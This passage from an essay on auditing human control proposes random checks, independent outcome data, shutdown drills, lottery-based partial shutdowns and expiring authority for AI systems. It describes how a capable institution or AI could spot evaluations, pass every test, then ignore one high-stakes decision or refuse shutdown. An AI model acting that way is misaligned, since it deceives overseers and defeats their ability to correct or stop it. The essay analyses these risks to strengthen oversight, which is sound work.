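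Auditors can guard against this by following cases for longer and choosing the date of the last check at random, so that the institution doesn't know when it can safely undo the effect. But following cases for years is expensive, and claimants move away or die. The results also come later, perhaps after the agency has replaced the software being tested.

An agency can also leave the outcome alone and falsify the data about it. If it supplies its own payment figures, it can report payments it never made, and a test of effects then only checks another formal record. The auditor should get outcome data from someone who doesn't answer to the agency, such as the claimants or their banks. In the Chinese pollution experiment, separate air-quality stations provided such a check, although a few paid likes were enough to make the appeals look more popular than they were. One of Volkswagen's settlements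 required the company to test its cars on the road with the same kind of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. Such tests are useful only if someone else can verify the results.

Independent data are easiest to get when people experience the outcome themselves. For example, a claimant knows whether her money arrived. But nobody can tell from experience whether an intelligence agency has deleted a file or a company has stopped training a model on someone's data. To check, an outsider would need access to systems the institution controls.

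### Decisions that nobody can test at will

Voters can dismiss a government, and operators may have the authority to shut down a power grid or an AI system that controls one. These may be the most important forms of human control, but an auditor could not test them by triggering them at random. Removing an elected government by lottery would destroy the right the auditor wanted to test, and a sudden shutdown could kill hospital patients.

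Drills can provide part of the answer. If operators practise a shutdown and the switch doesn't work, or nobody remembers the procedure, the authority to shut the system down is of little use. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires people who still have the expertise. The benefits agency could turn its software off on a randomly chosen day and see how many claims its officials can process without it.

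A successful drill shows that an institution can comply, but it is much weaker evidence that the institution would obey a real order if it stood to lose something. Everyone knows it is a drill, so *q* is 1 and the measured rate is 100% whatever the value of *r*. The institution also loses little by obeying, because the system will be running again by evening.

A partial shutdown that costs the company money would be a more informative test than a drill. A company that runs an AI system in ten data centres could let an outside body choose one by lottery and order the company to close it for a month. The company would lose revenue by complying. It might still refuse an order to close all ten, just as the benefits agency paid small corrections and ignored large ones.

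Past elections provide some evidence about whether governments leave office when voters dismiss them. But even if the last 20 governments to lose an election in a country all left, the chance that the next one would refuse could be as high as 14%. That estimate assumes that the next government resembles the earlier ones, which might not be true if it controlled far more capable surveillance or software.

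### An institution more capable than its testers

Whenever testers disguise tests as real cases, a capable institution has the advantage, because one missed clue is enough to reveal a test. Visible artefacts in images have already given some airport tests away, and the newest AI models recognise evaluations better than older ones do. Testers could use AI to build more convincing cases, but then they would have to trust that AI.

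A patient institution could pass every test without recognising any of them, by honouring ordinary decisions for years and ignoring people only once, when the stakes were high enough. Carrying out 10,000 corrections worth $500 each would cost it $5 million, which is little compared with the $1 billion at stake in a single decision it later ignores. Its perfect score on the earlier tests would be accurate but wouldn't show how it would treat that decision. This is the best argument that effects lose their advantage over records as institutions become more capable.

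A lottery among real decisions, by contrast, doesn't depend on the testers being clever. However capable the institution is, it can't predict a fair draw that it has no access to, and it can't find signs of a test in a case that is real. If people also learn the outcome for themselves, the institution can pass only by honouring their decisions. During the years in which the patient institution hides its intentions, for example, 10,000 claimants get money that they wouldn't have got if it had forged a log instead.

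Each argument is right about a different kind of decision. The lottery protects people when decisions are frequent, have visible effects and are small enough to randomise, and capability does little to weaken that protection. It offers little protection when one decision can settle everything that follows, because an institution that ignores people in that decision may never be tested again.

People could therefore avoid giving institutions powers that only a single, untested decision could take back. For example, they could grant an AI system authority over payments that expires after six months unless they renew it, and have an outside body choose a few offices by lottery where that authority ends early. Each withdrawal would be real, but the disruption would be small enough to accept, and outsiders could see whether the system had actually stopped making payments. This wouldn't help if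 the institution could keep operating without permission, so somebody else would have to control something it needs, such as its funds or electricity.
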